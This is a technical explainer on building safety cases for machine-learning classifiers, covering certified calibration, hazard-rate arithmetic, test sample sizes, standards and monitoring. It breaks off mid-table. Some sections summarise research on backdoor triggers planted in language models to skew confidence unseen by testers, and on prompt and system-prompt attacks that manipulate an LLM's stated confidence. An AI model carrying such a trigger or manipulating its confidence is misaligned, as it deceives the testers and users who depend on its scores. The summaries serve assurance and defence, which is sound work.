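A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a better one. Certification instead gives a proven limit on what any attack of a given size can do. Emde and colleagues start from two existing guarantees for each image: no change up to size $R$ can alter the label, and the score stays between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. These guarantees come from classifying many copies of the image with random noise added and combining the results, so they apply to this noise-averaged classifier and not to the original network.

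If the labels can't change, the worst case for the Brier score is easy to find. Every right label has its lowest possible score and every wrong label its highest:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[Z_i(1-l_i)^2+(1-Z_i)\,u_i^2\bigr],$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The worst ECE is harder to find because a small change can move a score into another bin. The researchers search for it numerically, and the search may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose label is right and can't change.

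| Size of change, $R$ | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, training against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The specialised training helped at the larger sizes but made almost no difference on ImageNet. Even the improved limits are too loose to support a safety argument that relies on calibration under attack.

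The permitted changes are also physically small. $R$ is measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so $R = 0.5$ allows all of them to change by about 0.009 each, or about two steps in an ordinary image file. Turning a three-by-three patch of pixels from white to black is a change of $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$, far above every limit in the table. The certificate therefore covers only small changes to the tested images, for one classifier, where the label is itself certified. It doesn't cover a sticker on the lens, an unfamiliar obstruction or a fault in the software that passes on the score.

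For the camera, the limits on individual scores are more useful than a limit on ECE. An engineer can count the obstructed test images for which the certificate does not rule out a "clear" label with a score of 0.9 or more. The vehicle could also accept a "clear" label only if the lower limit of its score is at least 0.9. Then, if an attacker had changed the image by no more than $R$, the original image would also have scored at least 0.9 for "clear". But Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image in their evaluation, which is far too many for live video.

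### Tampering with the model itself

None of these defences helps if someone has manipulated the model before testing. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a language model during fine-tuning. Half of the training examples contain the trigger, which can be an inserted phrase or a slight rewording. On these examples, training pushes the model's answer probabilities towards a pattern the attacker has chosen, and on the rest it proceeds normally. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably see ordinary scores.

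Attackers can do something similar with images. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Zeng and colleagues that alters training data so that a network becomes highly confident about inputs that the attacker chooses and that are unlike its normal data. If the camera's developers bought training images from an outside supplier, an attacker at the supplier could alter the images to make the classifier confident about one unusual kind of obstruction.

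A model's owner may also manipulate its confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to predict the correct label for these applicants but with low confidence, then uses this artificial uncertainty to justify putting them through a burdensome review.

In a test on credit data, the attacker targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after. ECE over all applicants rose only from 0.9% to 2.9% because the group was small, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in the targeted range of confidence scores.

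Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks the gap between confidence and accuracy in every confidence bin. A cryptographic proof shows that the scores come from the real model without revealing its weights. The check took 0.42 seconds per person on the credit data, but up to 333 seconds per image for the larger networks, or nearly four days for 1,000 images. The audit works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the targeted group. Failing it doesn't prove bad intent, since a model can be miscalibrated without anyone having tampered with it.

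### Attacks on confidence stated by language models

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to manipulate the confidence percentages that language models state. They altered questions with typos and synonyms and added distracting phrases to the system prompt. They tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical, legal and general questions.

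The attacks reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. Unlike the image attacks, they often changed the answers as well, and in the worst case they changed every answer that was originally correct. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made matters worse. The models are several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

All these attacks were designed to lower confidence. In the workshop assistant, lower confidence would send more answers to the engineers and might overwhelm them. An attack that raised the confidence of wrong answers would be more dangerous. A phrase added to the standing instructions is a particular concern because it affects every later question, including those from honest users.

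### Why the security claim needs separate support

Suppose tests support the claim that at most one accepted "clear" label in 1,000 is wrong at night. That rate applies to images that occur naturally. An attacker who finds one altered image of an obstructed road that passes as "clear" can use it repeatedly, and each resulting label will be wrong. Testing more natural images makes the estimate more precise but doesn't measure the error rate on images an attacker would choose.

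If attackers alter a share $a$ of the accepted images and a share $p$ of the resulting labels is wrong, the overall error rate is

$$(1-a) \times 0.001 + a\,p.$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, the rate is about 0.006, six times the tested figure. But an analyst can't reliably estimate $a$ from past driving, because it may be zero for years and then rise sharply when someone publishes an attack method. An attacker can also wait for the moment when a wrong label does the most harm.

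The safety case therefore needs a separate security claim, which should state who could alter the images, the training data, the model or the score, and what access each would need. The evidence might include an authenticated link between camera and classifier, signed model and calibration files, records of where the training data came from, and attempts by specialists to defeat the threshold. Keeping the scores private would also help, since the attacks in Obadinma and colleagues' main tests depend on reading them. This isn't enough by itself, because Galil and El-Yaniv's attack worked using only labels.

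The image experiments described here altered digital files rather than objects on a road. An attacker who can alter files inside a vehicle could also replace the whole image or change the label, so securing the link matters more than making the scores harder to manipulate. The rule that a radar warning overrides a "clear" label, whatever the label's score, still works if the attacker controls only the camera's images.

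## Calculating a residual hazard rate from confidence

The residual hazard rate is how often engineers expect a hazardous event after all protective measures have acted. For the camera vehicle, the event is holding speed towards an obstruction that both the classifier and the radar have missed. Its rate per hour is

$$\lambda = d \times a \times e \times b.$$

| Factor | Meaning | Clear weather | Fog |
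|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | Independent decisions per hour | 2 | 2 |
| $a$ | Share of decisions that end in an accepted "clear" label | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $e$ | Share of those labels that are wrong | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| $b$ | Chance that the radar also misses the obstruction | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda$ | Hazardous events per hour | 0.0000019 | 0.0095 |

In clear weather, the rate is 1.9 events per million hours, or about one every 526,000 hours. An analyst can then compare this rate with the acceptance criterion for the vehicle.

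The analyst can estimate $e$ by counting wrong labels in a test, or by assuming that the scores are calibrated and averaging 1 minus each score. The second method takes no extra work, but it underestimates the hazard rate if the scores are overconfident.

The multiplication also rests on several assumptions:

- Each decision is a separate approach to a place where the road may be obstructed, and an error on one approach doesn't make an error on the next more likely.
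- Slowing down is safe. If it sometimes leads to harm, the analyst has to add $d(1-a)f$, where $f$ is the chance of harm when the vehicle doesn't accept a "clear" label.
- The value of $e$ comes from the conditions in which the vehicle drives.
- The value of $b$ describes the obstructions that the camera has just mislabelled, which may be harder for the radar than obstructions in general.
- Nobody is manipulating the images, since an attacker can raise $e$ at will.

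The result also isn't a crash rate, because an obstruction may move away or the driver may brake.

### What a little fog does to the rate

Suppose fog fills 2% of the vehicle's operation. The overall rate is the average of the two rates in the table, weighted by time:

$$0.98 \times 0.0000019 + 0.02 \times 0.0095 \approx 0.00019$$

This is 1.9 in 10,000 per hour, a hundred times the rate in clear weather, and 99% of it comes from the fog.

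An analyst who averages each factor over all operation before multiplying gets a rate that is 17 times too low. The average of $e$ is 0.00198 and the average of $b$ is 0.00298, which gives about 1.1 in 100,000. The error arises because the camera and the radar get worse at the same time. The radar misses only one obstruction in 336 overall, but about one in 20 of those that the camera has wrongly labelled "clear", because most of those are in fog. The analyst must therefore multiply within each condition and then add the results.

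Relying on the scores would also underestimate the rate. If accepted "clear" labels still had an average score of 0.999 in fog, the analyst would calculate a rate of 5.7 in a million per hour even with the correct radar figures, but the true rate is 34 times as high.

The example assumes that the classifier accepts as many labels in fog as in clear weather. If its scores fell in fog and it accepted only 5% of labels there, with the same error rate among the accepted labels, the overall rate would be about 1.2 in 100,000. The fallback would then remove most of the added hazard.

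### Wrong "clear" labels and missed obstructions

Developers often report a miss rate, the share of obstructed roads that the classifier labels "clear". The formula needs the share of "clear" labels that are wrong. Let $m$ be the share of obstructed roads that receive an accepted "clear" label, and let $\pi$ be the share of decisions in which the road is obstructed. Both $\pi m$ and $ae$ are the share of decisions that end in a wrong accepted "clear" label, so

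$$e = \frac{\pi m}{a}, \qquad m = \frac{a e}{\pi}.$$

The same value of $e$ can belong to a good detector or a useless one:

| Roads obstructed, $\pi$ | Obstructed roads accepted as clear when $e = 0.001$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95% |
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Confusing $e$ with the miss rate can be dangerous. Suppose 1% of roads are obstructed and a report gives an "error rate" of 0.001, meaning $e$. An analyst who reads it as a miss rate calculates a hazard rate of $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.001$, or 2 in 100 million per hour, which is 95 times too low. Mistaking a miss rate for $e$ makes the hazard rate 95 times too high.

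Test sets add another trap, because engineers often include far more obstructed roads than the vehicle will meet. If the classifier in the middle row of the table were tested on 5,000 obstructed and 5,000 clear roads, it would accept 475 of the obstructed roads and about 4,793 of the clear ones as clear. The measured $e$ would be 9%, compared with 0.1% in use. The miss rate would be 9.5% in both, since it doesn't depend on how common obstructions are. It is therefore usually better to measure $m$ on obstructed roads, estimate $\pi$ from driving records, and calculate

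$$\lambda = d \times \pi \times m \times b.$$

This version still fails if the obstructions in use look different from those in the test.

### How many errors each barrier catches

The formula can also use diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a safety mechanism catches. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels the road "clear" in 19 of 10,000 decisions, and half of those labels score below the threshold. The threshold's coverage is 50%, and the other 9.5 in 10,000 are the product $ae$ in the example. If $w$ is the share of decisions with a wrong "clear" label before any protection acts,

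$$\lambda = d \times w \times (1-C_{\text{threshold}}) \times (1-C_{\text{radar}}).$$

When coverage is high, small differences in it greatly change how many errors get through. The radar's coverage falls from 99.9% in clear weather to 90% in fog, which lets through a hundred times as many errors.

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) measures a quantity very close to coverage. Its wrapper, SPROUT, calculates several uncertainty measures for each output and withholds the output if a second classifier judges it likely to be wrong. The surrounding system then has to handle a missing output, but it can detect this, unlike a wrong output. If the original error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the wrapper withholds wrong outputs at a rate $\phi_m$, the remaining error rate is $\varepsilon - \phi_m$ and the coverage is $\phi_m/\varepsilon$.

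SPROUT's second classifier was trained on results from 29 datasets and tested on four others, with eight kinds of classifier. In the best case, a logistic regression that detects network attacks had an error rate of 22.63%. SPROUT reduced it to zero by withholding 22.64% of outputs, so almost none of the withheld outputs were right. SPROUT did much worse with a decision tree on another network dataset. It halved the error rate, from 14.8% to about 7.4% of all outputs, but about 40% of the outputs it withheld were right. The remaining errors made up about 8.4% of the outputs that were not withheld.

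For the camera, these results mainly show how much coverage varies between datasets. Zoppi and colleagues didn't test deep networks designed for images. Even when the observed rate is zero, the true rate may be above zero, with an upper limit that depends on the number of test outputs.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compares five sources of confidence scores on two metrics. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs that it accepts and gets right. If the analyst counts only wrong "clear" labels, the remaining error rate equals the product $ae$, so it can replace both factors in the formula.

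On CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% was acceptable. The system would then accept 77% of images and mislabel 2.6% of those. The threshold would catch about 83% of the errors (its coverage), but more than half of the images it rejected would have been labelled correctly.

Ensembles had the best trade-off on all three datasets, which also included handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Ordinary softmax scores from a small six-layer network did surprisingly well on the traffic signs, but they couldn't reduce the remaining error rate as far as the other methods. A larger network's softmax scores were much less useful on CIFAR-10. Henne and colleagues chose these measures because calibration alone doesn't describe the trade-off between errors and lost function. The hazard formula supports that choice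 because it uses $a$ and $e$ rather than ECE.

### How many samples support one in a thousand

A test gives a count of errors, and the analyst needs an upper limit on the rate behind it. If $n$ independent accepted labels contain $k$ errors, the exact binomial limit is the value $u$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} u^j (1-u)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

At a true rate of $u$, a test would find $k$ or fewer errors with probability only $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the analyst has 95% confidence that the true rate is at most $u$. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, which is the source of the rule of three. Any errors raise the number of labels needed:

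| Errors found | Accepted labels needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The engineer has to fix the sample size before the test. Someone who adds labels after each failure and stops at the first pass has less than 95% confidence in the result. A classifier also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. With a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 labels. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

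Each condition needs its own sample, which can take a long time to collect. The vehicle in the example produces 1.9 accepted "clear" labels an hour, so it needs about 1,600 hours to collect 3,000. It spends only 2% of its operating time in fog, so collecting 3,000 in fog would take about 79,000 hours, or nine years of continuous driving. A fleet of 100 vehicles could collect them in about a month, provided someone could establish afterwards whether each road had been clear.

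Counting each video frame as a separate result overstates the sample size, because successive frames show almost the same scene. At ten frames per second, a camera records 3,000 frames in five minutes. Suppose 3,000 frames come from 30 approaches, and the model is either right on every frame of an approach or wrong on every frame. The sample then contains only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent results would give.

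Choosing the threshold on the same labelled data also requires more samples, because one of the thresholds may look good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for finding a threshold that meets a target error rate allows for this by applying the exact binomial limit to each threshold it tries and dividing the permitted chance of failure $\delta$ equally among them. The search halves the range of candidates at each step, so it tries only 13 thresholds for 5,000 images. With a total $\delta$ of 0.05, each threshold gets about 0.0038, and the number of labelled samples needed to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000, if the model makes no errors on them, rises from about 3,000 to about 5,600.

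The lowest target they report is 1%. With their stricter $\delta$ of 0.001, a target of 0.1% would have needed about 9,500 accepted images without an error, and they had only about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 for choosing the threshold. On harder tasks, low targets also made the method reject most images. With a target of 2%, it accepted only 21% of test images on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

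Because the guarantee doesn't cover shifted data, an engineer could choose a threshold on clear-weather images, obtain a valid error rate limit of 0.1%, and still see an error rate of 5% in fog. The limit would still be correct for clear weather, but the engineer would be wrong to enter it in the fog column.

### Weighting errors by how the system is used

The fog calculation divides operation into two conditions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the inputs into thousands of small cells. For each cell $i$, they estimate the probability $\lambda_i$ that the classifier mislabels an input there, and the probability $Op_i$ that the next input in use comes from that cell. The list of these second probabilities is the operational profile, and the overall probability of an error per input is

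$$\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

In their simplest example, the inputs are points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occurred.

The method estimates the error rate within a cell by testing many slightly altered inputs. The result can be very different from that of an ordinary test. A network for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 8.5%, but the method gave 23.4%, because many small changes to an image produced a wrong label. For the points on the square, the estimate was lower than the test error, at 0.49% compared with 1.8%. The method doesn't use confidence scores, so for the camera an analyst would count only errors that also pass the threshold.

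Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For images, they therefore used a compressed representation and tested only the most common cells, and they give no upper confidence limits for those results. They also acknowledge assuming that the available data follow the operational profile, although developers often collect balanced data instead.

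Another assumption is more serious for a safety argument. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the classifier's majority prediction there as the correct label. If the classifier consistently labels a new kind of obstruction "clear", the method would count those errors as correct. The researchers acknowledge that such cells would need human labelling.

### From missed frames to crashes

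ISCaP, the safety-case template in *The missing link*, multiplies three probabilities for each dangerous situation: that it occurs, that the component makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and that this sequence leads to a crash.

The worked example is a stopped car ahead. The component is a detector that uses laser scans at ten frames per second. Software that tracks objects keeps a car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and simulations showed that braking must then stop for another five frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore needs at least 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55. The researchers measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in single frames and calculated the chance of 14 misses from the upper limit:

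| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the share of scenes gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The researchers assume one such approach every 500 metres and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. Their final bound is $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame, which at 36,000 frames an hour allows a crash about every 126 hours.

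The bound is cautious in some respects, since few vehicles meet a stopped car at every junction. But almost nine tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their larger share is due entirely to the small sample of 67 frames.

The paper also calculates the upper limits with a normal approximation, which is poor for three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial limit at the same confidence level is 15.4% instead of 11.0%. Using the exact limit raises the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene from about 0.2% to about 3.7% and makes the final bound 16 times as high.

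The calculation treats misses in successive frames as independent. *The missing link* concedes that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, the chance of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated figure, however well the detector performed on other cars.

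Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied ISCaP to a camera-based detector. They first grouped the operating conditions by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and excluded two of ten groups in which the detector was unreliable. For the remaining groups they calculated

$$0.232 \times 0.0022 \times 1 = 5.1 \times 10^{-4},$$

where the factors are the rate of misperception, the rate of approaches to a stopped car per frame, and the chance of a crash.

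Taken literally, this allows about 18 crashes an hour. The figure is so high mainly because the first factor counts single images with a missed detection, whereas the original example required 14 misses in one approach. The 2025 figure is therefore not comparable with the 2021 one, and it is too loose to support a safety claim. It does show that the template makes such choices explicit, so a reviewer can check them.

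Salvi and colleagues also tested whether monitors could catch the dangerous misses during operation. They measured the safety gained, the hazard remaining, and the share of images on which the monitor intervened needlessly. Their own monitor intervened needlessly on only 3% of images but caught none of the dangerous misses. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of them but intervened needlessly on 77% of images. Neither monitor is attractive for a vehicle that slows at each intervention.

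### Why testing alone cannot support very low rates

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish the failure rates that critical systems need. If all we know about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is only about 50%. Passenger aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate of about $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testing for that rate would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

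For self-driving cars, they consider a target of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. At 30 miles per hour, this is $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which they round to $10^{-7}$. They add that the public may demand a rate ten or a hundred times lower.

They warn that testing is demanding even for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers must draw the tests at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly. The future must also resemble the past, and distribution shift breaks that assumption.

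One reply is that analysts usually know something else about a system. If they are 95% confident, from examining its design, that it contains no faults, then $n$ hours without a failure can justify expecting about $10n$ more. A manufacturer can also begin with a few vehicles and a modest claim. Ten thousand hours of testing could support the first 100,000 hours of use, and that experience would support the next claim. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the approach ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

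This reply doesn't help much with the camera classifier. The prior confidence has to come from understanding how the component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They would place little trust in the classifier and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can analyse. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a vehicle, because a system that guards against missed obstructions must also perceive the road.

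The hazard formula offers another reply, because it divides a rare event into more common ones. An engineer can test whether the camera is wrong once in 1,000 accepted labels and whether the radar misses one obstruction in 1,000, although nobody could easily test for 1.9 events in a million hours. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses the same division in the other direction, to turn a target for the whole system into a requirement for each component. If the target were $10^{-7}$ per hour in clear weather, the camera's $e$ could be at most

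$$\frac{10^{-7}}{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.00005,$$

which would take about 57,000 error-free accepted labels to support.

The weak point of this reply is the radar's factor, $b$, which must be the radar's miss rate on obstructions that the camera has wrongly accepted as clear. The vehicle meets one of these only every 526 hours in clear weather, so collecting the 3,000 needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.6 million hours. Testing the complete vehicle for a rate of 1.9 per million hours would take just as long. Dividing the event into factors therefore saves testing only if the analyst has other evidence that the radar doesn't fail in the same situations as the camera.

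Physical reasoning can supply part of that evidence, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. Engineers can also stage the rare cases by collecting objects that the camera has mislabelled and driving towards them with the radar running, in clear weather and in fog. A few thousand trials are feasible, although the staged objects are not a random sample of those the vehicle will meet.

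## Recording the assumption and checking it in operation

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 holds only for the conditions, model version and threshold that the engineers tested. All three can change after the analyst finishes the safety case. The analyst therefore needs to write down what the design assumes about the confidence score, and someone has to keep checking that assumption during operation.

### Four levels of reliance

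| Reliance on the score | What the design assumes | Evidence needed | Camera example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | An acceptable hazard rate even if the vehicle accepts every "clear" label | The vehicle slows for a radar warning, whatever the score |
| Ranking only | Wrong labels tend to score lower than right ones | Comparison of scores for right and wrong labels in each condition | Staff review the lowest-scored recordings first |
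| One-sided error bound | At most a stated share of accepted labels is wrong in each named condition | Count of errors above a fixed threshold, with an upper confidence limit for each condition | The vehicle holds its speed for "clear" at 0.9 or more |
| Numerical probability | Labels scored 0.99 are right 99% of the time, and likewise for every other score | Error counts in narrow score ranges, for each label and condition, plus evidence on whether sensors fail together | Sensor fusion, or a hazard rate calculated from the scores |

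A design with no reliance on the score can still use it, for example to smooth braking, as long as the analyst gives it no credit for safety. If one part of a design compares the score with a threshold and another part uses it in sensor fusion, the score must have the evidence required for fusion.

Evidence for a numerical probability is much harder to collect than evidence for a bound on one label's error rate. To measure accuracy near 0.99 to within half a percentage point, an engineer needs about 1,500 independent outputs. Five score ranges, two labels and four conditions make 40 groups, which together need at least 60,000 outputs. To put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate of "clear" labels, the engineer needs about 3,000 error-free outputs per condition, or 12,000 in all.

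A bound also needs new evidence when conditions change. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that uses a labelled sample to limit the share of wrong labels among those it accepts. When the researchers altered the brightness of ImageNet photographs, the share of wrong labels changed little, although the method accepted fewer of the correct ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of distortion, and the paper gives no guarantee under shift.

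### What the standards say

The specification closest to the camera example is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to make a safety argument for each project. The specification has sections on safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and on choosing metrics and thresholds. For operation, it covers collecting field data, re-evaluating the argument periodically and validating the model again after retraining.

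None of the specification's section headings mentions calibration, and those that mention confidence are about confidence in software tools. ISO has listed the specification for revision since February 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults. According to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), ISO 21448 has an annex on machine learning. The report covers all industries and has sections on detecting when to switch away from an AI component, keeping a system within safe limits, and drift and monitoring. It defines 17 terms, but not confidence or calibration, though it also adopts the vocabulary of another standard. The testing company Nemko points out that the report offers guidance, not mandatory requirements.

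Its planned successor, TS 22440, may be stricter, since its first part is titled "Requirements". The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. ISO/IEC began a separate project, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, in August 2024. The project proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, includes definitions, an overview of methods, and requirements.

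Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as outcome-based. Such standards set high-level objectives but don't prescribe how developers show that they have met them. The analyst therefore still has to choose a level of reliance and justify it.

### A complete entry for the camera

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend recording the reasons why a claim might fail, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as six wrong labels among 1,000 accepted at night. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as learning that the staff who judged the test images had already seen the classifier's labels. A reviewer can look for defeaters by writing a counter-case to refute the claim.

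The entry below relies on a one-sided bound. Its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 1,000 "clear" labels scored 0.9 or more is wrong, and at most 5% of obstructed roads receive such a label. Both limits apply separately by day and at night. |
| Conditions | Dry main roads and motorways in the tested region, with a clean lens. In rain, fog or snow, the vehicle rejects every "clear" label. |
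| Evidence | Random samples of separate approaches. By day, 1 of 5,000 accepted "clear" labels was wrong (95% upper limit 0.95 in 1,000). At night, none of 3,200 was wrong (limit 0.94 in 1,000). In each condition, the classifier accepted 30 of 1,000 obstructed roads as clear (limit about 4%). |
| Rebutting defeaters | Too many wrong labels in the monthly check; a collision after an accepted "clear" label |
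| Undercutting defeaters | A new kind of obstruction; a change of camera or lens; test images that also appeared in the training data; signs of tampering |
| Monitor | Each month, staff check up to 1,000 randomly chosen accepted "clear" labels per condition. Each week, software reports the share of labels accepted and how often the radar contradicts a "clear" label. |
| Trigger | The monthly test reaches its alarm value, any defeater appears, or a weekly figure moves outside its range from the original test |
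| Response | Vehicles reject every "clear" label in the affected condition, and so slow down, until engineers find the cause and a new test supports the claim. |
| Owner | The perception safety engineer, who can order this response without approval from the operations team |
| Re-test after an update | The claim lapses after any change to the network, temperature, threshold, camera or image processing. Engineers repeat both counts on new images before release. |

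The new images matter because engineers may have used the old ones to choose between versions of the model. They can still run both versions on the old images to see what changed.

Updates are harder to control when another company runs the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may change a model without notice, so its user can't assume that the tested version is still in use. The operator of the workshop assistant would have to get a contract that fixes the model version or treat every unexplained change in the scores as a possible update.

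### Checking the conditions during operation

The entry depends on the vehicle noticing rain. An uncertainty wrapper, the method that Gerber and colleagues studied, builds such checks into its estimate. It distinguishes three sources of error:

- **Model fit:** the network makes some errors even on good images. Engineers measure these by ordinary testing.
- **Input quality:** rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes errors more likely. A rain sensor or a second network can detect such factors for the wrapper's decision tree.
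- **Scope compliance:** someone may use the network where its developers did not intend it to work. A GPS position can show that a vehicle has left the intended country.

The tree's upper limit on the error rate for each group of images, $u$, comes from errors counted on separate calibration data, so it already includes errors from model fit. The wrapper then combines $u$ with an estimate $s$ of the probability that the input is outside the intended scope. If the analyst cautiously treats every output outside the scope as wrong, the combined uncertainty is

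$$s + (1-s)\,u.$$

With $u = 0.05$ for a rainy night and $s = 0.02$, the wrapper's estimate is 0.069. An overconfident softmax score doesn't distort this estimate, because the wrapper uses counted errors. But the calibration data must represent the intended conditions, and the accuracy of $s$ depends on the scope check.

The tree's sudden jumps between groups are hard to remove without creating other problems. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on simulated images of pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but they are harder to interpret and take longer to run.

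The vehicle can also vary its limit on acceptable uncertainty. In their 2022 paper on architectural patterns, Groß and colleagues suggest a looser limit at very low speed, where a collision would do less harm. They cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less protection.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, applied a wrapper to traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of about 30 images, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added nine kinds of disturbance, such as haze and motion blur. Combining the labels within a series made them more accurate, but the combined label then needed its own uncertainty. Suppose three images of a sign have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05:

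| Rule | Combined uncertainty | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.001 | Assumes independent errors, although dirt on the lens affects every image |
| Take the lowest | 0.05 | Tends to select overconfident estimates |
| Take the highest | 0.2 | Often too cautious to be useful |

The researchers instead gave the decision tree facts about the series, such as its length and the share of earlier labels that agreed with the combined label. They report that this improved the uncertainty estimates. The calibration and test images had artificial disturbances drawn from the same set of weather and road settings, so the study doesn't show how the wrapper would handle a disturbance outside that set.

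Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, tested wrappers on networks that identify types of blood cell. They used samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements each, and set the upper limits at 99% statistical confidence. For lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, the simplest wrapper had a Brier score of 0.00311. A wrapper that also used the network's label scored slightly better, at 0.00286. Overconfidence made up about a tenth to a fifth of the remaining calibration error, so most of that error came from estimates that were too cautious.

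These are good results for familiar data. However, the researchers built no scope check, because every sample came from the intended use. All donors were healthy, and only 33 of them supplied the calibration data, so the study provides little evidence about patients whose blood looks different.

### Monitoring when the correct labels arrive later

When the camera labels a road "clear", the vehicle's recording of the next few seconds usually shows whether it was, so staff can check a random sample of accepted labels. Checking only collisions and complaints would not reveal the ordinary error rate or the errors that happened to do no harm.

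If staff recalculate an ordinary significance test after every label, they will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Suppose the claim is an error rate of at most 0.001, and the operator wants to detect a rate of about 0.005. The test value starts at 1. Each wrong label multiplies it by

$$\frac{0.005}{0.001} = 5,$$

and each right label multiplies it by

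$$\frac{0.995}{0.999} \approx 0.996.$$

The operator raises the alarm if the value reaches 20. When the true rate is 0.001, these changes balance out on average, so the expected value stays at 1. The chance that the value ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it.

Suppose the 120th, 260th and 410th labels are wrong:

| Labels checked | Wrong labels so far | Test value |
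|---|---|---|
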